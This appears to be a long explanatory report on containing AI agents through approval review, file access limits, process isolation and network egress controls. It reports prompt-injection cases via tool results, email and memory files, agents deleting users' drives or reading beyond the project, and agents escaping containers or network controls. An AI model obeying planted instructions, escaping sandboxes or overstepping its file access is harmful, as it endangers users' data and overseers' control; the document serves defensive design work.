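Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test automatic approval against prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate was only 0.09% even without an approver. Automatic review in the Codex coding agent had a clearer benefit for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting attack success from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks used a browser connection built for the test, without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension.

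An approver that stops 83% of oversteps cuts their frequency to about a sixth, but the worst possible overstep is just as harmful. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Careful people also disagree about such cases, and Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

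### Hostile content and changing tools

A tool that passes every check can still return hostile content. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to GitHub, the code-hosting service. The connector may be free of malware but still load a project description that contains planted instructions. The attacker's text then enters the prompt even though the allowlist worked as intended. The harm this can cause depends on which other tools the agent is permitted to use.

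The tool may also change after someone approves it. A developer can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, but the operator of a remote tool can alter its behaviour at any time without changing its name or arguments. Anthropic recommends testing unreviewed remote tools on fake data first. Pirch and colleagues call for fixed registration, which prevents anything the agent installs later from replacing a trusted tool but can't stop a remote operator from changing what that tool does.

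Argument policies address part of this. If the agent may send messages only to the user's own account, a planted instruction to write to a stranger fails, whichever tool delivered it. A cap on payments still holds after a remote tool becomes malicious, provided the harness enforces the cap itself. But these policies can't correct a false summary or prevent a harmful call that looks exactly like a proper one, such as a $40 refund to a customer who is lying.

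The rules also take a lot of work to write. AgentDojo's four small environments already have 74 tools, and every argument that could do harm needs a condition, which someone must revise when the tool changes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that writing Progent's policies by hand is error-prone, and that hostile tool results may lead the automatic updates to relax them. Progent's solver catches any such expansion, but someone then has to decide whether to approve it, and that decision has all the weaknesses of approval prompts. On the second benchmark, most of the attacks that got past the model-written rules used tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues stopped these attacks with handwritten rules, but a person had to know in advance which tools to trust.

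## File access limits

File limits apply later than tool limits, when a program tries to open, change or delete a file, and they cover every program that a command starts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 77, a shell command bypassed a restriction the harness had placed on its own file tools. In 52, a filter on the text of commands failed, often because many different commands can delete the same file. A file access limit doesn't depend on recognising those commands.

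### What read and write limits each prevent

Read limits mainly prevent theft, since an agent can't leak a password file it can't open. They also limit what the model's provider receives, because the agent usually sends the contents of every file it reads to a model in the cloud.

Limits on write access stop an agent from destroying files and from changing files that the computer, or a later session of the agent, will load or run.

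Of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues found real harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. By this count, write limits matter about five times as often as read limits. But the true share of leaks is probably higher than 17%, because people notice a missing folder sooner than a copied password. In 8% of cases the affected user never noticed anything, and these were typically credential thefts that security researchers had reported.

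Read and write limits are each weaker without the other. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the guide to Claude Code's sandbox, warns against letting an agent write to shell startup files or to folders that hold installed programs. Code planted there can later run outside the sandbox, where the read limit doesn't apply.

### How the operating system enforces the limits

A program must go through the kernel to open a file. The kernel looks up the path, checks the program's permissions, and then opens the file or returns an error. Agent sandboxes add restrictions at this step, and every process that a restricted program starts inherits them. If the agent runs a test suite that starts a script that starts a third program, the same limits apply to all three.

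On macOS, agents use Seatbelt, the built-in sandbox. The harness starts each command with a profile of rules about what the command may do, and the kernel blocks any operation that breaks those rules.

Linux agents mostly use bubblewrap or Landlock to limit file access. Bubblewrap builds a separate view of the file system before the command starts, in which a folder can be writable, read-only or missing. Landlock keeps the existing view but lets a process give the kernel a list of folders and the operations allowed in each. The process can tighten these rules later but can't loosen them, so they also bind an attacker who takes over the process.

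These mechanisms are fast enough to apply to every command. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox built on Landlock that adds about five milliseconds to a command's start. The same command took about 44 times as long from start to finish in a Docker container. The difference matters for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute.

The main drawback is that someone has to choose the rules before the command runs. If a build needs a file outside the permitted folders, it fails, and neither bubblewrap nor Landlock can prompt the user for permission. Many harnesses then offer to run the command again without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes that were too strict for the work or too permissive inside their own boundary contributed to 41 of the 290 reports. They also found that repeated offers to leave the sandbox lead users to turn it off entirely.

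### Mounted folders and path rules

A developer can limit file access by choosing which folders are visible to the agent, or by writing rules about paths. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, takes the first approach. It runs the agent's code in a virtual machine and mounts a folder the user selected, which makes the folder appear inside the machine. The only other part of the user's disk visible to the code is Claude's configuration folder.

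OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Codex's path rules, which are still in beta. Each rule assigns "read", "write" or "deny" to a path, and a narrower rule overrides a broader one. For example, a user can make a project writable but deny access to the files in it that hold passwords. If two rules name the same path, "deny" takes precedence.

The approaches differ most in how they treat a folder that nobody thought to mention, such as one containing a user's scanned passports. The agent can read the passports if it has access to everything except a list of denied paths, but not if it has access only to mounted folders. Path rules can be as safe as mounting if they deny everything by default. Codex's rules can be set up this way, with access only to the project and the system files that common tools need.

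Path limits can also fail because a path is only a name. A link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so Anthropic advises developers to resolve links before checking a path. The same precaution applies when deciding what to mount. The file behind a name can also change after the check. According to *Sandboxing*, Zed's guide to its code editor's agent, the editor on Linux holds on to the approved folder itself instead of looking up its name again.

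Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion. In Codex's path rules, permission to write includes permission to delete. A no-delete mode suits a user who wants an agent to add reports to an archive without removing anything. Its protection is limited, though, because an agent that can write to a file can usually erase its contents. Overwriting was also more common than deletion in Zhong and colleagues' reports.

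### Why most agents can read the home folder

Unix, which dates from around 1970, was designed for computers that many people shared. Each file has separate permissions for its owner, a group and everyone else. These permissions stop one user from reading another's files, but a program runs with the identity of whoever started it, so it can open anything that person can open. This was a reasonable design when people worried more about the other users of a machine than about their own programs.

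Phones limit each app's access to files because people install many apps written by strangers. Android gives each app its own Unix user identity, so it can keep apps apart with permissions once used to separate people. iPhone apps also have their own storage. A game can't open a banking app's files, even though both apps belong to the same person.

Desktop agents mostly follow the Unix model for reading and add something closer to the phone model for writing. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex runs with the user's own permissions and by default can read files "almost anywhere". OpenAI decided against using Windows's phone-style system for isolating apps because it suits programs whose needs are known in advance, whereas Codex might start a shell, a package manager or any other program on the machine.

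OpenAI's solution shows how much agents depend on the older model. On Windows, Codex runs commands under separate user accounts created for the purpose. Windows normally stops one user from reading another's profile folder. This built-in limit would have kept the agent from reading most of the real user's files. OpenAI had to lift it to keep the agent useful, so its setup program gives the new accounts permission to read that folder.

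Other coding agents have similar defaults. The table's entries for Claude Code and Codex are current as of May 2026, and its entry for Cursor covers version 2.0.

| Agent | What shell commands can read in the sandbox | What they can write |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The whole computer, except denied folders | The project folder |
| Codex | Almost the whole computer | The project and temporary folders, except version history and agent settings |
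| Zed | Most of the file system | The project and a temporary folder, except version history |
| Cursor | The file system, except files the user has told Cursor to ignore | The project and a temporary folder |
| Claude Cowork | The mounted folders | The mounted folders, if their mode allows it |

The Codex and Cursor entries come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*. Codex's sandbox is on by default, whereas Claude Code users have to turn theirs on. If its sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless an administrator has changed that setting.

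These defaults can surprise people. The forum post *Cursor agents should be restricted from access of files outside the project* describes an agent that searched the user's home folder after being asked to fix compilation errors. The user noticed only because macOS, which separately protects some personal folders, began showing permission prompts.

A stricter default looks practical. Wang and Zheng argue that a sandbox on a developer's machine should deny access to the rest of the home folder unless someone grants it. They ran four common development tools unmodified under Sandlock after granting each its temporary folders, though four tools are a small sample. Zhong and colleagues note that many programs read settings from the home folder, but a user can grant access to those settings without exposing SSH keys, which log the user in to other machines. Claude Code can already block the home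 folder and reopen only the project. Such a rule would have prevented the agent in Anthropic's phishing exercise from reading the cloud credentials.

### Accidental deletion

In November 2025, a user reported that the agent in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, had deleted their entire D: drive while trying to clear one project's cache. Attempts to recover the files largely failed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, and Google said it was investigating. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* reports that the agent had been running in Turbo mode, which lets it execute commands without asking.

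Several users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported similar losses in July 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained that the model had most often tried to change the home folder setting to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most of these cases happened in full-access mode, with the sandbox and automatic review off. One developer lost nearly everything on a Mac, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. OpenAI responded by steering users towards safer settings and adding safeguards.

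Limiting writes to the project folder would have prevented most of the damage in these cases. The model would have made the same mistake, but the operating system would have blocked deletions outside the permitted folders. But this protection depends on which folder the user opens. If someone starts an agent in their home folder, the whole home folder counts as the project, so the limit doesn't protect the files in it.

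Write limits also can't protect the project from the agent that is working on it. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 58% of the harmful cases happened inside the project, where the agent needed write access to do its job. The rest affected system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). Confining writes to the project could have prevented at most about 29% of the cases, and read limits perhaps another 13%. Some of the agents already had sandboxes, so the figures probably leave out accidents that a sandbox stopped.

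### Files that take effect later

A project folder can contain agent settings as well as source code, and some of those settings make the harness run commands automatically. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code loaded a project's settings at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so opening a stranger's project just to look at it could run the stranger's commands. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code read project settings only after the user accepts the trust prompt.

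The repair protects people who open a hostile project. It offers less protection when an agent changes the settings of a project the user already trusts, because the new settings take effect the next time the harness loads them. Codex reduces this risk by making its settings folders read-only inside a project that the agent can otherwise edit.

Ordinary project files can have the same effect. Zed warns that its agent could alter a build script, which would run with the user's full permissions the next time they build the project in a normal terminal. Some editors also run parts of a project automatically to analyse the code. A write limit can't prevent this if it lets the agent edit build scripts. The user can review the changes before running anything, or run the project in a sandbox too.

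Memory files make write limits more important, because an agent loads them as instructions at the start of every session. They can include notes about the user's preferences, project guidelines and the saved state of scheduled jobs. Normally, a planted instruction on a web page can affect the agent only while the page is in its prompt. If the agent copies that instruction into a memory file and starts 20 sessions a day, it will read the instruction 600 times in 30 days, so even a model that usually ignores planted text has many chances to follow it. The text may also be more persuasive in a memory file, where it appears among the user's own standing instructions.

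Confining writes to one project limits how far a planted instruction can spread, since an instruction in that project's memory file won't load in other projects. A memory file in the home folder may load in all of them. If a team shares its project guidelines through version control, one altered file can also reach every colleague's agent. Cowork's virtual machine doesn't rule out the spread of planted instructions, because Claude's configuration folder is one of the two folders it mounts.

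The safest option is to make memory files read-only while the agent handles outside content and have the user approve each change. But an agent that can't update its notes loses what it learned when the session ends, which defeats much of the purpose of memory. Anthropic expects more products to scan memory for planted instructions at startup. Scanning is less disruptive, but like other filters it will miss some attacks.

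### Snapshots and backups

An agent needs to change the project, so the remaining option is to make its changes reversible. Of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell what happened to the data, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to undo. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a developer who recovered files from backups after GPT-5.6 Sol started to delete their home folder.

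Backups limit the damage an agent can do, and they don't restrict its work. If a project took 400 hours and the computer saves a snapshot every hour, deleting the project loses at most an hour's work, plus the time needed to restore it. This holds only if the agent can't delete the snapshots too.

Git, the version-control system many developers rely on, is an incomplete backup. It doesn't save uncommitted work, files outside the project, or files the user has told it to ignore, which are often sensitive or large. It also keeps its history in a folder inside the project, where an agent with ordinary write access can erase it. Codex and Zed make that folder read-only for agents with ordinary write access. In Zed, this protection also prevents the agent from saving its own commits from inside the sandbox. Codex also recommends write access only for projects under version control, and read-only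 access for other folders.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that handles recovery more thoroughly. When an agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees its changes as if they had been made to the original files, and YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command. At the end, the user reviews the changes and commits or discards them. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot but can't commit anything itself. Sandlock can also hold back an agent's changes until someone accepts them.

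To test YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 routine jobs in which a command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the agent avoided the damage in only one job, by asking the user first. With YoloFS, the agent saw a list of changed files after each command, and it undid the damage in eight jobs. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job, but the user could still restore the original files. On 112 ordinary file tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with YoloFS (99%) as without it (98%), and the user had to answer less than half as many prompts with YoloFS.

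The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. After a real session that changes hundreds of files, a tired user might commit everything without reviewing it. The agent in the test was also trying to do its job properly. A hijacked agent would have no reason to undo the damage, which would leave the user's review as the only check.

Snapshots don't protect against theft, because restoring a file doesn't erase the attacker's copy. Although the user can replace a stolen password, nobody can make leaked customer records private again. By default, YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent reads from the home folder, but lets the agent change files freely within the staged copy. Backups can even make theft slightly easier, because an agent that can read them has another copy of every secret, including those the user has since deleted from the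 original files.

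## Process isolation

File rules work only if the kernel that enforces them has not been compromised. Every program an agent starts sends requests to that kernel, and a flaw in how it handles one can give the program control of the whole machine. Process isolation reduces this risk by limiting what the agent's code shares with its host. The options range from a separate region of memory to a complete simulated computer.

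### From a process to a virtual machine

The levels of isolation differ mainly in which software handles a program's requests for files, network connections and other resources, known as system calls.

An ordinary process has its own memory, which other programs normally can't read. It shares nearly everything else with the user's other programs, including the kernel, the disk, the network and the user's identity. Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock restrict this access, but the host's kernel still handles every call they allow. The security introduction for gVisor, an open-source isolation project, describes a program confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise".

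A container gives a group of processes its own file system, process list and network. From the inside it looks like a separate computer, but all containers on a host share the same kernel, so a kernel bug in one is a bug in all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). To escape, an attacker needs one usable kernel flaw or a careless setting that exposes part of the host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) measured how well frontier models can escape containers with deliberately added weaknesses, and Claude Mythos Preview has already saturated the test.

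gVisor adds a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's system calls with its own code. If a process requests its own ID number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a private table, and nothing reaches the host's kernel. For some other calls the Sentry needs the host, and it then makes a call of its own from a short permitted list. To get out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's Linux kernel, which share no code. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in its chat product, claude.ai.

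The extra kernel slows some work down. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, gives the slowdown as 2–5 milliseconds per new network connection and 20–40% on sequential file reads. Users of a chat agent would hardly notice, because the model takes 500–3,000 milliseconds to respond. Large software builds spend more of their time on files, and Wang and Zheng warn that gVisor can cause speed and compatibility problems for build tools. Programs also can't use any Linux feature that gVisor's developers haven't rebuilt.

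A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor on the host isolates the virtual machine from the host, with help from the processor. Code that takes over the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and to reach the host it must also compromise the hypervisor or the software that simulates the machine's disk, network card and other devices.

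Small virtual machines, or microVMs, keep that software to a minimum. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, simulates only a disk, a network card and a one-button keyboard for resets, and starts in under 125 milliseconds, according to AWS. According to a summary of the system's research paper, *Firecracker* (2020), each machine has a memory overhead of about 3 MB, compared with 131 MB for QEMU, a general-purpose alternative, and Firecracker's main weakness is disk performance. Hosted agent platforms such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox use Firecracker, according to *SideKernel* (2026).

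A full virtual machine has the same kind of boundary but simulates more hardware, such as a display. That makes it more convenient for desktop programs, but it also gives an attacker more software to search for flaws, so it can be less secure than a machine that simulates less. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that virtualisation hardware alone doesn't make a system safer, since the supporting software on the host often runs without a sandbox. Firecracker addresses this by entering a restrictive sandbox before it starts the guest.

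The start times in the table come from Wang and Zheng's comparison, which doesn't include a full virtual machine.

| Level | What the agent's code shares with the host | What an attacker must defeat | Start time | Main inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process with kernel rules | The kernel, and whatever files and network the rules allow | The kernel, or a gap in the rules | 6–30 ms | Someone has to write suitable rules |
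| Container | The kernel | The kernel, or a careless setting | about 300 ms | Someone has to build and update an image of the software |
| gVisor | The kernel, through a short list of calls | The Sentry, then the kernel | about 200 ms | Some Linux features are missing |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor and a few simulated devices | The hypervisor or device software | about 100 ms | Disk access can be slow |
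| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor and many simulated devices | The hypervisor or a larger body of device software | Usually longest | It reserves memory and boots a whole operating system |

How much start time matters depends on how often the agent has to wait for it. An agent that runs 40 commands a minute, each in a new container, would spend 12 seconds of every minute waiting, compared with about a quarter of a second in Wang and Zheng's process sandbox. An agent that keeps one virtual machine running all day waits only once, so slow startup is a weaker argument against virtual machines for long sessions.

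Many coding agents still run on a shared kernel. *SideKernel* treats containers as weaker than microVMs, but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because the answer depends on what the attacker can do.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic didn't expect the office workers who use Claude Cowork to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that didn't rely on their approval. Cowork's first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, using Apple's virtualisation software on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. The virtual machine had its own Linux kernel, file system and process list, while the user's credentials stayed in the host's password store.

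Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms in this design. The guest kernel enforces four of them, so they might fail if the agent gained root (administrator control over the guest). The other two are enforced outside the guest kernel and would still work. They are probably the hypervisor and vsock, a channel between the guest and the host, since Anthropic names these two as the boundary around the mounted folders. A hijacked agent with root could still ruin those folders, but it couldn't open the rest of the disk.

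Anthropic deliberately kept the four inner mechanisms simple. Docker went further in its product for coding agents, which runs each agent in a microVM. The agent can use administrator rights inside the microVM, and Docker's *Isolation layers* identifies the hypervisor as the boundary that matters. Each microVM also has its own copy of Docker's container software, because an agent that controlled the host's copy would have full access to the host.

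Cowork's original design had another advantage over Claude Code because no process outside the virtual machine was authorized to exempt a command from confinement. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to confine each command, and a planted instruction or a tired user can lead that process to run a command unconfined.

But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. So Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. Claude can now respond after a crash and help the user find the cause. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network available to any code the agent runs. That is a good argument about the agent's code but a weaker one about the harness, which now processes untrusted content on the host. An ordinary software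 flaw in the harness could expose the user's computer even if nothing escapes the virtual machine.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, updates to the machine could break them, and some had to work with databases or other programs on the host. Docker's local MCP servers run on the host too. A hijacked agent may therefore be able to damage a database through a permitted server, however well the virtual machine isolates the agent.

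Mounted folders also give the agent access across the isolation boundary. When a user mounts a project directly in Docker's microVM, the agent's edits appear on the host immediately. Docker also has a mode where the agent can only read the original project and works on a private copy, and the user chooses which changes to bring back. This mode helps protect against damage inside the project, where most of the harmful cases in Zhong and colleagues' study of file misuse happened. It doesn't prevent theft, since the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including any passwords saved there.

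The virtual machine also kept out the user's security software. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors each computer's programs for signs of an attack. Security teams that evaluated Cowork found that this software couldn't inspect anything inside the virtual machine, which appeared as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A monitor inside the virtual machine would let security teams see activity there, but an agent with root access could tamper with the monitor.

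### How browsers moved the boundary

Web browsers had a similar problem, because they run strangers' code on computers that hold private files. Until the late 2000s, most browsers ran as a single process with the user's privileges. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the code that displayed a page could often read the user's files or install malware.

In 2008, Google's Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, divided this work between two parts, which Barth, Jackson and Reis describe in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*. The rendering engine interprets web pages inside a sandbox, and the browser kernel handles files, the network and the screen. For example, the browser kernel lets the rendering engine upload a photo only if the user has selected that file.

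Barth and colleagues examined 129 vulnerabilities that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in one year. Of these, 54 let an attacker run arbitrary code, and 38 (70%) would have been inside Chromium's sandbox. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel. Eight of those 11 came from poor checking of requests to the operating system. More sandboxing wouldn't have helped with these, since some part of the browser has to make those requests. An agent's harness has the same weakness if it carries out requests on the host without checking them properly.

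The sandbox protected the computer but not the user's accounts on other websites. An attacker who took over a rendering engine could act for any website and obtain the cookies that kept the user logged in. Barth and colleagues acknowledged this limit, which they had accepted because stricter separation would have broken existing sites, which often combine content from several sources. A page from one site could include a frame from another, and both ran in the same process.

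A stronger barrier in the same place wouldn't have solved this. One product of the time ran all of Firefox inside a virtual machine, which helped keep attackers away from the user's files. But the browser still held the user's data from every site, and the virtual machine also kept the user from uploading their own photos.

Over the next decade, people kept more of their private data on websites, and attackers increasingly targeted it there. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome responded. Chrome's response became more urgent after researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time. These attacks could let a web page read other data in its process even if the browser had no bugs.

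Site isolation gives each website its own processes. If a news page contains a frame from a bank, the frame runs in a process reserved for the bank. The browser records which site each process belongs to and refuses its requests for another site's cookies or saved passwords. If the news page requests the bank's account data as though it were an image, the browser can also block the response before it enters the news page's process.

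Chrome's site isolation took five years and about 450,000 lines of new or changed code. In a test on ordinary users, it increased memory use by 9–13% and slowed the first appearance of a page by at most 2.25%. In the six months before the launch, Chrome received nine reports of bugs that bypassed the separation between sites. In the six months after, it received two, and site isolation mitigated both.

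Site Isolation still had gaps. Images and scripts from other sites could enter a page's process, and the browser sometimes had to let data through when it couldn't confirm what type it was. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Site Isolation covered every site on desktop from Chrome 67, but on Android it began in Chrome 77 with only the sites that users log in to. It also depends on the operating system to keep processes apart.

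Chrome kept its original sandbox alongside site isolation. Chromium's *Site Isolation* page explains that the sandbox helps protect local files and devices, while site isolation helps protect other websites. Each protects only the resources it separates from the attacker.

### An assistant that reads and sends mail

An email assistant can leak confidential information even when it runs in a microVM with no known flaws and no mounted folders. For example, an assistant that sorts a lawyer's email and answers routine messages might read a message with a planted instruction to send the latest settlement offer to an outside address. If the model obeys, the assistant finds the offer in the inbox and emails it.

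The mail service received an ordinary request with a valid credential, and no code attacked the host or tried to leave the virtual machine. Isolation could not prevent the attack because the private data, the attacker's text and the ability to send messages were all on the same side of the boundary. Similarly, in Cowork, a planted instruction led Claude to send files out through a permitted service without any breach of the virtual machine.

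Wang and Zheng say of their own sandbox that confining a single process can't break up this combination, because a legitimate step often needs all three parts. According to gVisor's introduction, an attacker who takes over a program likewise keeps whatever access its sandbox has. A stronger virtual machine would make the lawyer's computer safer but leave the settlement offer just as exposed.

The assistant has much the same problem that Chrome had before site isolation. Operating systems keep the memory of different programs apart, but Pirch and colleagues found no equivalent separation between the results of different tools in the four assistants they examined. They suggest giving each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs, and labelling each piece of text with its source.

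Wang and Zheng's sandbox supports a similar division. A developer can split a task into stages with different permissions and connect them through a narrow channel. One stage might read the incoming message without access to the network or the rest of the inbox, and another could send the reply without reading the message. This separation is hard to achieve because a useful reply usually depends on what the message says. As with CaMeL, planted text can still distort the information passed between stages.

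Separating clients is easier than separating the steps of a reply. If the lawyer has 50 clients, the assistant could use a separate session for each, with its own prompt and access only to that client's mail and files. A hostile message from one client could then expose that client's data but not the other 49 clients'. Running each session in its own virtual machine wouldn't achieve this if every machine used the same credential for the whole inbox. Separating clients also makes the assistant less useful for finding a precedent across all the lawyer's cases.

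### Why other limits depend on isolation

Some other limits fail if process isolation fails, even though isolation looks secondary in the mail assistant example. If the agent's code takes over the host's kernel, it can bypass the file rules that the kernel enforces. It may also be able to change a network filter on the same machine or read credentials that the harness was keeping from it.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for isolating the supervisor, the software that checks an agent's requests and records its actions. It argues that the supervisor's controls are only as strong as its isolation from the agent. An agent that takes over the supervisor can bypass the rules and alter the logs.

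A file rule can fail because it has a gap or because an attacker breaks out of the container. Suppose the attacker has a 10% chance of breaking out and, if the container holds, a 1% chance of finding a gap in the rules. The files then stay protected with a probability of 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%. Reducing the chance of a gap to 0.1% raises this only to about 90%, while reducing the chance of a breakout to 1% raises it to about 98%.

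These probabilities are invented, and the true ones depend heavily on the agent. Ordinary file rules will usually stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder by mistake, because such an agent isn't looking for kernel flaws. An agent that can find and exploit new flaws needs a stronger boundary. Wang and Zheng's sandbox relies on the host's kernel being sound, and they recommend a microVM for hostile programs on shared machines.

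Even that may not be enough for the most capable agents. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes the conclusion of a security test that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Just Security reports that OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox and breached outside companies. Hypervisors and gVisor were among the mature components that held up in Anthropic's products, but their record against earlier attackers is limited evidence that they will withstand more capable ones.

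Abdollahi and colleagues propose putting the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines, with the processor's security hardware protecting each from the other and from the host. All of the agent's file and network requests go through the supervisor's machine, which also holds the credentials. Even if the agent takes full control of its own virtual machine, it can't change the supervisor's rules or read the credentials. The supervisor's machine also logs each request, which gives security teams a record the agent can't alter, but the log doesn't show everything that happens inside the agent's machine.

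The prototype runs on a small development board with modified firmware. It slowed file access by less than 15% but cut network bandwidth by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues expect these slowdowns to have little effect on typical agent tasks, which seems plausible for an agent that mostly waits for a model to respond. The design still depends on the hardware, the firmware and the supervisor's software being sound. Misuse of authorised remote services is outside its scope, so it wouldn't stop the lawyer's assistant from emailing the settlement offer.

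Some limits are enforced outside the agent's machine and can still hold after the agent takes that machine over. If a mail service lets a token read messages but not send them, the agent still can't use that token to send mail. A network filter on a separate machine can also keep working, provided the agent has no other route out and can't take over the filter too.

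## Network egress limits

Egress is network traffic leaving an agent's environment. Developers limit it to prevent private data from leaking and to keep the agent from reaching other people's systems. They often use one list of permitted addresses for both purposes, but a list can achieve one without achieving the other.

The lawyer's email assistant needs only one outside service, the mail provider. If a filter blocks everything else, a hijacked assistant can't probe a hospital's servers. It can still email the settlement offer to a stranger, because the filter has to allow the mail provider.

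A test machine may hold no private data and be able to reach only a server that supplies software packages. An agent on that machine has nothing to leak, but it can attack the package server and, if it succeeds, use that server's own internet connection. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI test agents that got past their network controls through such a server. An indirect path is a route through a permitted service that has wider access than the agent.

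The systems at risk may also belong to the agent's owner. An agent inside a company's network can often reach internal services that accept requests from any machine on that network. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) therefore recommends blocking internal addresses too, unless the agent clearly needs them. Egress limits offer much less protection against attacks that stay inside one application, such as reading another customer's records through the application's own database.

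### Levels of network access

| Limit | What the agent can still do | Keeps private data in? | Keeps the agent out of other systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Connect to any address | No | No |
| Blocked destinations | Connect to any address not on the list | Barely | Only the listed ones, and not reliably |
| Allowed destinations | Use every function of the permitted services | Only if no permitted service can pass data to outsiders | Yes, apart from the permitted services |
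| Checks on the request and the account | Make approved kinds of request from approved accounts | Better, but an approved request can still carry data | Yes, apart from what approved requests can do |
| Cached content only | Read stored copies of public pages | For browsing, but not for connected apps | For browsing, but not for connected apps |
| No network | Use the files and software already on the machine | Yes, while the isolation holds | Yes, while the isolation holds |

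A list of blocked destinations is a weak limit because there are many ways to reach the same site. In *LLM WikiLeaks* (2026), agents reached one US regulator's website through 26 relay services, so blocking any one of them would have changed little.

An allowlist, or list of allowed destinations, usually depends on a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that handles all of the agent's outgoing traffic. For example, when an agent runs a command to install a package, the sandbox gives the command no direct route out, so it must connect to the package registry through the proxy. The proxy checks the registry's name against the allowlist, then makes or refuses the connection. If the name isn't listed, Claude Code's proxy prompts the user, unless an administrator has set it to refuse automatically.

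Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can't see what a connection carries, and it may not reliably see where the connection is going. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's proxy relies on the hostname the program gives it, and that code in the sandbox may be able to give a permitted name and reach a different host. SplitBench, Houlamy and colleagues' system for testing coding agents, has a stricter proxy that rejects a connection if the encrypted session names a different host from the one requested, or if a permitted name resolves to an internal address. Wang and Zheng's sandbox looks up each permitted name once, at the start, and keeps using that address, so nobody can redirect the connection later by changing where the name points.

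The proxy also has to cover every route. Docker sends all ordinary connections from its microVMs through a proxy on the host and by default turns off UDP, a simpler way of sending data. The firewall around GitHub's Copilot cloud agent covers less. GitHub says it applies to programs the agent starts through its shell tool, but not to MCP servers or the steps that set up the environment, and warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

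Even an imperfect allowlist can prevent leaks better than instructions to the model. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on a small open model in 480 runs. Defences in the prompt gave limited protection against leaks, while allowlists and checks on redirected links worked considerably better. A stronger model would probably follow the prompt's warnings more often, so the gap may be smaller for the best current agents.

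### The February phishing exercise

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs of a prompt that an employee had pasted into it. With only 25 runs, the true rate could be as low as 80%, which would still be very high.

The model's built-in defences had nothing anomalous to catch, because the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. A model that refused every request to send a credential would fail at many legitimate setup jobs, since logging in to a service involves sending it a credential.

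Either a file rule or an egress rule could have stopped the theft. The file rule would have protected only the files that someone thought to deny, while the egress rule would have protected anything the agent could read, including the project's source code, as long as the attacker's address wasn't on the allowlist.

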